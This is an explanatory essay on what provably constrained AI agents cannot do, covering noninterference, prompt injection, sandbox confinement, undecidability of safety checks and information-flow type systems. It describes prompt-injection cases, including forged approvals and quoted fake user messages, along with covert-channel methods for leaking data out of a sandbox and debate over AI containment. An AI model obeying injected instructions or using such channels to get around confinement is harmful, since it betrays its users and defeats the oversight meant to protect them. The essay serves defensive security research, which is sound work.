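# What constrained AI agents provably cannot do

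## What it means to prove that a constrained agent cannot do a task

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can search a mailbox, edit a file, send a message or move money, and it works through a request step by step with little supervision. Since it acts with its user's permissions, a mistake or a deception can do real damage, so developers constrain it. They may run it inside a sealed environment (a sandbox), keep text from strangers away from the part that chooses actions, or check each action before it runs. These constraints also prevent the agent from doing some useful tasks. An agent with no internet connection cannot book a flight, and with subtler constraints it is less obvious which tasks are ruled out. Some of these tasks are provably impossible under the constraint, however capable the model is. The proofs use ideas from computer security and programming-language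 theory, where researchers studied constrained programs for decades before language models existed.

A user might tell an assistant to "do what Jane's email says". The assistant's planner is the model that chooses actions and is allowed to call tools. For safety, the developer has prevented the planner from seeing the text of any email. Jane may want a meeting, a file, or nothing. The right action depends on her email, which the planner can't read, so even a more capable planner could only guess.

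### How an email can take over an agent

Most agents run in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The program keeps a conversation history that begins with the developer's instructions and the user's request. It sends this history to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the result to the history and queries the model again. The model receives the whole history as one string of text, regardless of who wrote each part.

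That last detail makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, hoping the agent obeys them. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the standard case in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. A user asks for a summary of the inbox, one email contains an order to forward all files to the attacker, and the model processes the request and the order in the same context.

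Trusted input comes from the user or the administrator. Untrusted input is content that an attacker may have written, such as emails and web pages. Jane's email counts as untrusted even if Jane is a friend, because anyone can write an email and the agent may be unable to tell who did. Confidentiality fails when a secret influences something the public can see. Integrity fails when untrusted input influences an action that the designer meant to protect. Confidentiality and integrity vary independently. In the examples of Costa and colleagues, a search of a corporate database returns confidential but trusted data, while a search of the public web returns public but untrusted data. Jane's email raises an integrity problem, and most of what follows concerns integrity, though the mathematics came from work on secrets.

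### Tasks, architectures and noninterference

A task specifies, for every pair of a trusted input u and an untrusted input d, the set A(u,d) of actions that count as success. If u is "do what Jane's email says" and d is "please accept Thursday's invitation", then A(u,d) contains accepting the invitation, and perhaps also accepting it and sending Jane a short reply. An action can be a sequence of tool calls, so the definition covers long jobs as well as single steps. Costa and colleagues define a task in nearly the same way, as a function from the possible states of the agent's data to the sets of action sequences that would solve the user's request.

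An architecture is the fixed arrangement of models, tools, checks and permitted information flows within which an agent works. A proof needs to consider only the set of functions f, from (u, d) to actions, that the architecture can realise as the models and prompts inside it vary. The architecture can do the task if at least one of those functions satisfies f(u,d) ∈ A(u,d) for every u and every d. To prove that it cannot, one must show that every function in the set fails this condition, including the one it would realise with a perfect model. Costa and colleagues take the same approach when they study what different planners can express, asking only whether some model exists with which the planner succeeds. A low benchmark score does not prove that an architecture cannot do a task, since next year's model may raise the score.

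The constraint that matters most for Jane's email is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* for computers that several people share. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, says that one party is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs that the second later sees. Formally, for every sequence of commands, the second party must see the same outputs if the first party's commands are removed and the machine is run again from the same starting state.

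For an agent, the first party is whoever wrote the untrusted text, and the outputs are the protected actions. If deleting the text never changes the protected action, then two different texts d and d′ cannot lead to different actions, because each must match the run in which the text is missing. Noninterference for an agent therefore comes down to

f(u,d) = f(u,d′) for every u, d and d′,

where f returns the protected outputs only. The designer decides which outputs those are, and a good deal hangs on the decision. Costa and colleagues discuss the request to read the top three emails and send them on as a Slack message. A planner can do this without looking: it calls the mail tool, then tells the messaging tool to send "whatever the mail tool returned". The choice of tools and the recipient stay the same whatever the emails contain. If the designer protects only those choices, the task is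 compatible with noninterference. If the designer also protects the body of the message, it is not.

Rushby points out that noninterference states a policy without specifying how to enforce it. A proof that noninterference rules out a task therefore holds whether the developer enforces the policy with a sandbox, labels on data, or a second model. *Trident* (2026) uses a second model, letting only a model without tools read untrusted data.

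### The basic result

If we ignore computability for now, a deterministic agent that satisfies noninterference can do a task exactly when, for each trusted input u, there is one action that lies in A(u,d) for every d.

To prove this, first suppose that such an agent does the task. For a given u, it takes the same action for every d and succeeds each time, so that action lies in every one of the sets. Conversely, suppose that each u has an action acceptable for every d. Then an agent that looks up this action and performs it does the task, and it satisfies noninterference because it ignores d.

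Costa and colleagues call a task "data independent" when the sets share an action in this way, and "data dependent" otherwise. Data-dependent tasks can be ordinary. In one of their examples, the agent must read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. No single action is correct in every case, because the agent must create an event if there is a request and leave the calendar alone if there isn't.

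An agent that picks its action at random, with probabilities that may depend on u but not on d, still cannot guarantee success. Suppose that Jane's email is either "accept the invitation" or "decline it", and that no action counts as doing both. The agent accepts with probability p and declines with probability q, and p + q is at most 1, so the smaller of the two is at most 1/2. Flipping a fair coin achieves 1/2 on either email, which is the best possible worst case. If there is a third possible email, "propose Tuesday instead", and no action counts as doing more than one of the three, the three probabilities sum to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/3.

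The same argument covers any number of inputs. If no action is acceptable for more than one of k possible untrusted inputs, then the agent's chances of success on the k inputs add up to at most 1, so its worst-case chance is at most 1/k. The agent attains this bound by picking uniformly at random among k actions, one acceptable for each input. Real emails can contain thousands of different requests, so the guaranteed chance of success on "do what Jane's email says" is close to zero, though it improves if the planner may learn a few bits about the email.

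A task can be impossible even when the sets of acceptable actions overlap, as long as no action belongs to all of them. Suppose Jane writes to arrange a call, and her email offers one of three pairs of days: Monday or Tuesday, Tuesday or Wednesday, or Monday or Wednesday. Any two of these emails have a day in common, but no day suits all three, so every deterministic agent that cannot read the email fails on at least one of them. Choosing among the three days uniformly at random succeeds with probability 2/3 whichever email arrives. No agent that cannot read the email can guarantee better, because each day is acceptable under only two of the three emails, so the agent's probabilities of success on the three emails sum to at most 2. With k disjoint sets, the best possible guarantee is 1/k.

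These are worst-case figures, and the worst case is sometimes the wrong thing to look at. If nineteen of every twenty of Jane's emails ask the assistant to accept a meeting, an assistant that always accepts will be right 95% of the time without reading any of them, but wrong every time she wants to decline. That may be tolerable for routine scheduling, but less so when an attacker chooses the email or the action is a bank transfer.

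There are two ways to avoid the result, and both change its premises. The specification could count "ask the user what Jane wants" as success, so one action would be acceptable for every email. Or the user could read the email and type the instruction, which moves the content from d to u. Both return work to the user, and Costa and colleagues warn that when agents keep asking for confirmation, people get tired and approve whatever appears.

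### Properties of one run and properties of many

Noninterference is awkward to check because its definition compares what an agent does on d with what it does on d′. A run is the record of one execution from start to finish, such as one in which the agent opens the mailbox, reads message three, sends a reply and stops. Some rules apply to each run separately. An example from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A run breaks this rule at the first network write after a file read, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Such a rule is a safety property, which means that every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could comply. The rule that every request must eventually get a response is not a safety property, because however long a request has waited,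 the response might still come.

Noninterference fits neither description. Suppose that in one run, Jane's email says "accept" and the agent accepts. If the agent would have declined had the email said "decline", then the email controls the action and noninterference fails. If it would have accepted anyway, noninterference may well hold. The run looks the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether noninterference holds. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Formally, a safety property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty when the set of all its possible runs is one of the permitted sets.

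Showing a violation of noninterference takes just two runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point in applying the theory to agents. The usual safeguard is a monitor, a program outside the model that sees proposed actions and allows, blocks or changes them. A monitor sees only one run, but it can still guarantee noninterference by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking every protected action once the agent has opened an email. That rule also stops agents that open the email but ignore it.

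### Three kinds of limit

The basic result is that no rule for choosing actions is right every time if the right action depends on a fact missing from the rule's input. A designer can create this situation on purpose, as with Jane's email, but it also arises when the agent is allowed to read everything. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have invented it, and everything the agent can observe, including the results of any checks it can run, is the same in both cases. The agent must therefore act on the email with the same probability p in both cases. It carries out the attack with probability p if the approval is fake, and blocks a legitimate refund with probability 1 − p if the approval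 is real. These probabilities sum to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. This is the case k = 2 of the bound above, with "act" and "do not act" as the disjoint sets.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are clear about its scope. It does not prove that such a pair of states exists in every deployment, and a trusted verifier that correctly reports whether the action is appropriate removes the difficulty. Their experiments show how easily a current model goes wrong. An automated attacker rewrote emails, in three attempts of up to 15 rounds each, to make an assistant send a message that its user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user in the thread. All of these failures were avoidable in the theorem's sense,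 because a rule of sending only when the user's own request authorises it would have prevented them. But that rule would also ignore a real approval that arrived by email, and the theorem applies to that case.

A task is undecidable when all the information is present but no program can work out the answer in every case. Suppose the user gives the agent a computer program and asks whether the program will ever stop. Untrusted input plays no part and there is exactly one correct reply for each u, so the task passes the test of the basic result. Yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly for all programs, which is why the basic result had to set computability aside. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, reports that agent loops with external memory and recursive tool use are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation.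 No general procedure can therefore predict correctly, for every such agent, whether it will ever perform some forbidden action.

Undecidability rules out a checker that always answers and is right about every agent. It still allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that handles only agents or policies of a restricted form, so the survey goes too far in concluding from it that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. For example, *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies policies for tool calls that keep count of things, such as money sent so far. Whether such a policy is nontrivial is undecidable if the policy may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. But an algorithm exists for a restricted class of policies whose counters only go up, and this class can express spending caps and the revocation of access.

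Some proofs show that a certain rate of error is unavoidable. Ray's running example is an email assistant that must never send personal data to an unapproved recipient. Deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement, and some harmless texts will resemble harmful ones whatever signals a judge relies on. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful messages and 20% of harmless ones. If it is made stricter, it will miss fewer harmful messages but block more harmless ones. A classical theorem by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson gives the lowest possible rate of false blocks for each tolerated rate of misses. Ray applies this theorem to agents. As long as blocking a message does not change what the agent proposes next, no rule or combination of judges using the same information can achieve a lower rate.

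These error rates depend partly on how much information the filter has for telling harmful cases from harmless ones. If the two kinds of case look exactly alike, the error rates sum to at least 1, as in the refund example, and if they never look alike, both rates can be zero. Most filters fall between these extremes, where better evidence about each case can lower the error rates. A more capable model helps only if the current one isn't making full use of the evidence it has.

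### Losing the task or losing the guarantee

If the developer lets the planner read Jane's email, the planner will probably follow its instructions without trouble. The proof shows only that the agent cannot do so while the email has no influence on its actions. People can easily misread "the agent cannot do the task" as a claim about ability, when the agent may be able to do the task and be prevented only by a guarantee.

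Costa and colleagues measured both task completion and successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. A basic planner running GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. With checks that block consequential tool calls once untrusted data has entered the history, the same planner and model completed 37.5%. Across the whole benchmark, 152 prompt injections succeeded without the checks and none with them. Many of the banking tasks resemble Jane's email, since they tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the researchers consider blocking such tasks the intended behavior. The researchers' own planner, FIDES, which keeps untrusted results out of the history where it can, completed 52.5% of the banking tasks with the checks in place, so at least 15 points of the basic planner's loss came from reading more than it needed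 to.

An impossibility proof for noninterference does not automatically carry over to weaker formal guarantees, such as the explicit secrecy that Costa and colleagues prove. They judge full noninterference too restrictive because, after any tool call that might read a secret, it would in effect forbid every call that might write somewhere public. Explicit secrecy stops the agent from copying secret data into public places, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

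Another way to get the task done is to make a deliberate exception. One kind, called endorsement, accepts an untrusted value as trusted. Another, called declassification, releases a secret on purpose. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a small formal language for agent programs and shows that a plan without endorsements complies with the policy even if an attacker has taken over the model that wrote it, provided that the developer labels data sources correctly and guards the sensitive tools. If a plan endorses untrusted data, that data can pass the checks, which is how the two successful attacks in the paper's tests worked.

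A user who types "do what Jane's email says" has arguably already made the endorsement. Qu and colleagues take roughly this view. They hold that when a user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, actions that follow from it are authorised within the scope of the delegation. This seems right as an account of what the user wants, but the agent still has to establish that Jane wrote the email and that her request falls within the scope, which brings back the problem of the forged approval.

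Qu and colleagues also propose a condition on an agent's judgements that is looser than noninterference. Let J(q,d) be the agent's decision on query q and untrusted data d, and let δ be inserted content that does not change the correct answer. They require J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where d ⊕ δ is the data with the insertion. The decision must therefore stay the same under irrelevant changes to the data, rather than under every change, as noninterference requires. An agent can satisfy this condition and still accept when Jane writes "accept" and decline when she writes "decline", provided that flattery in the email makes no difference, so the argument from disjoint sets no longer applies. The difficulty is then deciding which changes are irrelevant. An attacker who writes the whole email can also change the relevant content, which the condition allows to affect the decision.

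## What a sealed sandbox cannot deliver and what cannot be checked about it

The bluntest way to enforce noninterference is to seal a program inside an environment that no information can leave. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the program's answer, but worries that the program will also pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, which gives the customer evidence for a complaint, a leak usually leaves no trace. The confinement problem is to run any such program, however malicious, so that nobody except the customer can learn anything about the data from it. Lampson accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement, as long as none could leak.

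An AI agent that reads a client's tax records is in the same position as Lampson's program. The client may distrust the company that built the agent or worry that a prompt injection will take over the agent, and confinement would address both concerns.

### Channels out of the sandbox

The program could leak data in obvious ways, such as keeping it in memory until the program's owner next calls it, writing it to a file the owner can read, or sending the owner a message. Lampson sorts the routes for leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places where the operating system holds information that the confined program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs.

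Even a file's open or closed state can serve as storage. If the operating system refuses to open a file that another program has open, the confined program can open a file to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and an outsider can read the bit by trying to open the same file. With two more files to keep sender and receiver in step, the program can send a stream of bits without writing to any file. Lampson's remedy is to give the confined program a private copy of the file whenever someone else wants to write to it, so the outsider is never refused. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for an early time-sharing system, describes a similar method, in which one process fills a table shared by the whole system and another checks whether it is full.

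Each of these leaks is fairly easy to close once someone has noticed it. But Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that covert channels are typically side effects of trusted software working properly, so looking for bugs is not enough to find them all.

Channels that depend on speed are noisy because other programs also affect the load, but they can still carry messages. Suppose the confined program can slow the machine only slightly, so that an outsider who measures the speed guesses each bit correctly 51% of the time. If the program sends the same bit 50,000 times and the outsider goes with the majority, the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 20,000, assuming the errors are independent. Better codes need fewer repetitions. Lampson's general point is that any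 nonzero effect on the machine is enough to send a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

### Tasks that a perfect seal rules out

Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. He considered this impractical because even ordinary input and output involve calls to the operating system.

A perfect seal is noninterference applied to the secret instead of the untrusted email, so the basic result applies here too. No sealed program, however capable, can do a task that requires an outsider to receive different things for different secrets. The tax agent can work out what the client owes and show it to the client, but it cannot file the return, because the tax office must receive different figures for different incomes.

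The client can read the figures and file the return personally. This is declassification by hand, and it is safe only if the figures contain no hidden data. A malicious program might encode other data in the last digits of a deduction.

A sealed program cannot in general bill by usage, because a fee based on how long the program ran may depend on the data and so leak information about it. Limiting the bill to 1,024 possible amounts reduces the leak, but the bill can still carry 10 bits. Lampson's solution, called masking, is to let the customer determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer would set the fee in advance, as with a purchase order, and the program could refuse the job, but only before seeing the data, because a later refusal would itself carry a bit.

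To mask a covert channel, the operating system must hold the program to a load that the customer has specified, by slowing it down or making needless disk accesses. Lampson thought this conceptually straightforward but possibly inefficient. A more efficient option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate, but how much that helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a program would need about 250 years to leak a gigabyte of email, but less than five minutes to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Real seals are therefore imperfect even when configured correctly, and operators misconfigured several sandboxes in 2026.

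### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Sealing a program prevents it from doing many tasks, so a developer might prefer to check each program in advance and give the safe ones full access. Computability theory limits what such a checker can do.

The limit starts from Turing's halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program p and input x, whether p halts on x. Suppose a program D could. One could then write a program G that takes a program p, uses D to find out whether p halts when given its own code, and does the opposite, looping forever if D answers yes and halting if D answers no. When G receives its own code, it halts exactly if D answers that it does not, so D is wrong about G. Running a program long enough will confirm that it halts, if it does, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never will.

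Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. Franco and Gershenson (2026) state it precisely in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. If a set C of programs contains either all or none of the programs that compute any given function, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it belongs to C, unless C is empty or contains every program.

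The proof assumes that a program that runs forever without producing anything lies outside C. (If it lies inside, the same argument works for the complement of C.) Let q be any program in C. To find out whether a machine M halts on input w, we can build a program that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then behaves like q. This program computes the same function as q if M halts on w, and never produces anything if M does not. It belongs to C exactly when M halts on w, so an algorithm that decides whether programs belong to C would solve the halting problem.

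The condition on C matters for checking agents. A checker can tell whether a program contains a delete command by reading its text, because this is a property of the text and not of the function the program computes. If the language offers no other way to delete, a program without that command provably cannot delete anything. The theorem rules out a checker that also recognises every program that contains the command but never runs it.

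*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that confidentiality is harder to check than a ban on a specific operation. If a program breaks such a ban, anyone who watches it for long enough will see the violation, so a checker can eventually confirm every unsafe program, though not every safe one. For confidentiality, the paper compares everything a program publishes under two different secrets, ignoring timing, and proves that no checker can eventually confirm every leaky program or every leak-free one. Two outputs that match so far may differ later. If one output is shorter than the other, the program may have stopped, which would reveal something about the secret, or it may just be slow.

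### When access rights can leak

Researchers met the same obstacle when they tried to check who could gain access to files. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models an access-control system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running process, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. If certain rights are present in the table, a command can add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. A system leaks a right if some sequence of commands puts that right into a cell that did not contain it.

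Tripunitara and Li give a small example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns one file, and nobody has the right to read anything. The only command that grants the read right requires the giver to have it already, so the read right can never leak, however many files Alice creates. The ownership right leaks as soon as Alice creates a file, because she becomes its owner, which shows that a leak in the technical sense can be harmless.

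Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system, by showing that the table can act as a computer. Their proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. Each possible move becomes a command that tests for the current state and symbol and replaces them with the new ones. When the machine moves past the end of the tape, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a right leaks would solve the halting problem. Applying the same construction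 to a universal machine, which can run any program, produces a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table. Ray's undecidability result for agent policies with two counters arises in a similar way, because simple rules can simulate a computer.

Harrison and colleagues stressed that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, but said they would have to work on restricted or individual cases. They found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, though they admitted that such systems are not very realistic. Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable but leaves it PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems.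 Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in the proof about single-operation systems, but the main theorem still holds.

A better solution was to use a fixed set of commands instead of letting each designer write new ones. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, analysed a model that researchers had developed in response to the undecidability result. Users and files are points in a graph, and an arrow from x to y lists the rights that x has over y. If a user x has the right "take" over y, x may copy any right that y has. If x has the right "grant" over y, x may give y a copy of any right that x has. Users can also create new points and remove rights they hold.

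If all the points are users, p can obtain a right over q exactly when someone already has that right over q and a chain of take or grant arrows links that holder to p. The arrows may point either way, because users can cooperate. In one of Snyder's examples, user a wants a right that c has, but a can only grant rights to c, not take them from c. User a creates an object d with take and grant rights over it, and gives c the grant right over d. Then c grants the wanted right to d, and a takes it from d.

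New points cannot join two groups of users that had no link before, so the answer depends only on the starting graph, even if the graph grows without limit. A more complicated condition covers graphs that include files, and algorithms can check either condition in time proportional to the size of the graph. Both conditions assume that everyone cooperates, so Snyder also worked out when a user can steal a right that no owner grants, and how many users must conspire to pass a right along.

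The restriction need not make a system useless. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that the question is undecidable whenever owners may decide who uses their files. For a well-known scheme of this kind, by Graham and Denning, they give an algorithm that runs in time cubic in the size of the input. The general question is undecidable because of the freedom to invent commands, which a working system may not need.

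### The argument that containment is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the halting problem to a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human minds. They model the AI as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. They call the AI containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

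1. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R,D) that always answers, correctly, whether running R on D would harm humans.
2. Take any Turing machine T and input I. Write a program HaltHarm that first runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and finishes in finite time.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly if T halts on I.
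4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would thus reveal whether T halts on I, for every T and I. No algorithm can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

So far the theorem is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine, that D can include any input to a Turing machine, and that the machine's language contains HarmHumans(). They conclude that containment is incomputable.

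The proof is sound as far as step 4, but a lot depends on how it defines containment. Never letting the machine act would prevent all the harm, but the definition excludes this strategy because it also blocks harmless runs. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the formal problem by supposing that people have already contained the machine perfectly and asking whether those people could then verify that it is harmless. The theorem is about that verification and gives no reason to think that the machine could escape.

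### Does the theorem apply to a particular AI?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a reply within weeks. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and researchers have verified much larger programs, including an operating system.

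This is correct, and whether a single program is safe on a single input is always decidable in the technical sense. Either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer, though nobody may know which.

Undecidability can arise for a single program that must handle unlimited inputs. Franco and Gershenson describe a simple agent that asks a computer to run a program p on the user's input x and, if p returns a result, to run a dangerous program q. The agent requests q exactly when p halts on x. If p is an interpreter that can run any code, no algorithm can determine for every x whether the agent will request q. Restricting the agent to a list of approved tools does not solve this if the list includes an interpreter, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data.

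CSER responds to cases like this by arguing that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that even superhuman performance on human tasks would not require doing so. Alfonseca and colleagues disagree, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that machines meant to help with epidemics or poverty cannot be restricted in this way. Neither side proves its claim about what a useful machine must be able to do. But agents in 2026 commonly write and run code, as Franco and Gershenson note, so CSER's proposal would mean giving up a capability that developers currently want.

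The exchange mostly passes over a less restrictive option, which is to let an agent run arbitrary code in an interpreter that has no command for opening a network connection. A proof that the code never opens one is then a proof about the interpreter, so it holds for every program the interpreter could run. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by assuming that the machine's language contains HarmHumans(). That assumption is easy to avoid for a specific operation, such as deleting a file. It is much harder to avoid for harm in general, because a program can harm people through text that persuades them to do something, and no single command corresponds to that.

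CSER also holds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose behavior is unpredictable in principle. Pérez-Acle gives a short program that tests each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. Ordinary programs are rarely this hard to predict. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, a test run of 128 steps exposed every program that Pérez-Acle knew to be unsafe. This supports CSER for accidental failures, but an attacker who knows about the test can write a program that performs the forbidden operation only after step 128.

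### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

A checker that cannot classify every program can admit the programs it proves safe and reject all others. The Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs, called eBPF, works this way. So does proof-carrying code, in which each program arrives with a proof that the receiving computer checks. Alfonseca and colleagues write that people must at best accept a small but positive rate of error, but if a checker of this kind is correct, its only errors are rejections of safe programs.

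Some such errors are unavoidable, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one for any checker that never approves an unsafe program. The constructed program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and perform the operation, so the checker would have approved an unsafe program. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but never approved. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. Extending the checker to approve it produces a new checker, and the same construction then gives another safe program that the new checker never approves.

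That program is contrived, and the losses in practice come mostly from crude checks. Pérez-Acle measured these losses on models of programs tiny enough to check exactly. The simplest rule rejects any model that contains the forbidden operation. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a rule that rejects any model that publishes anything accepted 35.3% of the safe three-state models and 10.9% of the five-state ones. These figures are weak evidence about real agents, but they suggest that the share of safe programs a crude rule rejects can grow quickly with program size.

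Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, similarly accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations that engineers have already proved to be aligned, with a guarantee that the system always halts. The hard part would be finding operations that are both provably aligned and useful. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), sealing an AI in a box, shielding it and demanding proofs each sacrifice generality, a limit on checking time, or exactness.

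### Running a program instead of predicting it

Real computers have finite memory and agents usually run under time limits, so questions about them are decidable in principle, but they can still be very hard to answer. Franco and Gershenson prove that predicting whether an agent with a bounded context will make a dangerous request can be PSPACE-complete, even for one fixed agent whose full description the checker can read. A checker that can only query the agent may have to try every possible context. If the context has 20 entries and each can take 10 values, there are more than 10²⁰ contexts to try.

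Pérez-Acle proves a related result for programs with a time limit of T steps. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well before the limit, its answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend time roughly proportional to T on this program, at least when programs can simulate one another efficiently. In that time, the developer could have run the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation.

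Undecidability theorems do not prevent the sandbox from blocking a harmful call, because the sandbox does not need to predict whether the program will make it. The sandbox can run HaltHarm without anyone knowing whether T halts, since the harmful call will fail if the program ever reaches it. This only works for harms that the sandbox can block, and covert channels show how hard it is to find every harm that needs blocking.

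Undecidability limits only the checker, so an agent whose safety nobody can prove may still be able to do every task its user wants, unless the developer refuses to run it without a proof. Confinement limits the agent directly. The sealed tax agent cannot file the return, even if its developer has proved that it would file it honestly.

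## Secure programs that type systems and flow labels reject

Sealing the whole tax agent is stricter than noninterference requires. The agent could safely book an appointment with an accountant, as long as nothing about the booking depended on the client's income. Information-flow control is meant to permit such actions by labelling data and tracking what it influences.

Dorothy Denning proposed in 1976 that the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label above both, called their join. The simplest lattice has two labels, public (L) and secret (H). Information may flow from L to H but not from H to L, and a value computed from public and secret data is secret. The same rules apply to integrity, with "trusted" in place of L and "untrusted" in place of H, so what follows about secrets also holds for Jane's email.

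### Typing rules

A program can leak a secret explicitly, by copying it, as in public := secret. It can also leak one implicitly, by letting the secret determine which instructions run. If public starts at 0, the program "if secret then public := 1" reveals whether the secret is zero without copying it. Dorothy and Peter Denning described in 1977 how to check for both kinds of leak before a program runs. Volpano, Smith and Irvine turned the check into a type system in 1996 and proved it sound, meaning that it accepts only secure programs.

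Each variable x has a fixed label ℓ(x), and the label ℓ(e) of an expression e is the join of the labels of its variables. The checker also keeps a label called pc, for "program counter", which records the data that the program has tested on the way to the current line. It starts at L. Writing ⊔ for the join and ⊑ for "may flow to", the two main rules are:

- The assignment x := e passes if ℓ(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ ℓ(x). Both the assigned value and the reason for reaching this line must be allowed to influence x.
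- The branching command "if e then c₁ else c₂" passes if c₁ and c₂ both pass with pc raised to pc ⊔ ℓ(e).

The first rule rejects public := secret, because H may not flow to L. In "if secret then public := 1", the test raises pc to H, so the assignment rule rejects public := 1.

Under these rules, two runs that start with the same public values but different secrets also end with the same public values, provided that both finish. Researchers call this guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference. It holds because both runs take the same branch at a test on public data. They may take different branches at a test on secret data, but neither branch can assign to a public variable. A program that loops forever when the secret is 1 can still pass, and anyone who notices that it has not finished learns something about the secret.

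### Why some secure programs must fail the check

The program "if secret then public := 1 else public := 1" always leaves public at 1, so it is secure. The rules reject it anyway, because both assignments come after a test on a secret. They also reject an agent that checks an email for an invoice and replies "Thank you, received" either way, even though the reply doesn't reveal whether the email contains one.

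An extra rule could accept identical branches, but it would miss branches that compute the same value in different ways. A flow-sensitive type system accepts some other secure programs by letting a variable's label change when the program assigns to it. *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (Russo and Sabelfeld, 2010) gives the example "secret := 0; if secret then public := 1", which is secure because the program overwrites the secret before testing it. The rules above reject this program, but a flow-sensitive type system accepts it.

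No list of extensions can be complete, for much the same reason that Rice's theorem holds. A program that runs a Turing machine M on an input w and then executes public := secret is secure exactly when M never halts on w. A type system that always gave an answer and accepted exactly the secure programs would therefore solve the halting problem. Rajani and Garg (2018), in *Types for Information Flow Control*, also conclude that no sound type system can accept every secure program.

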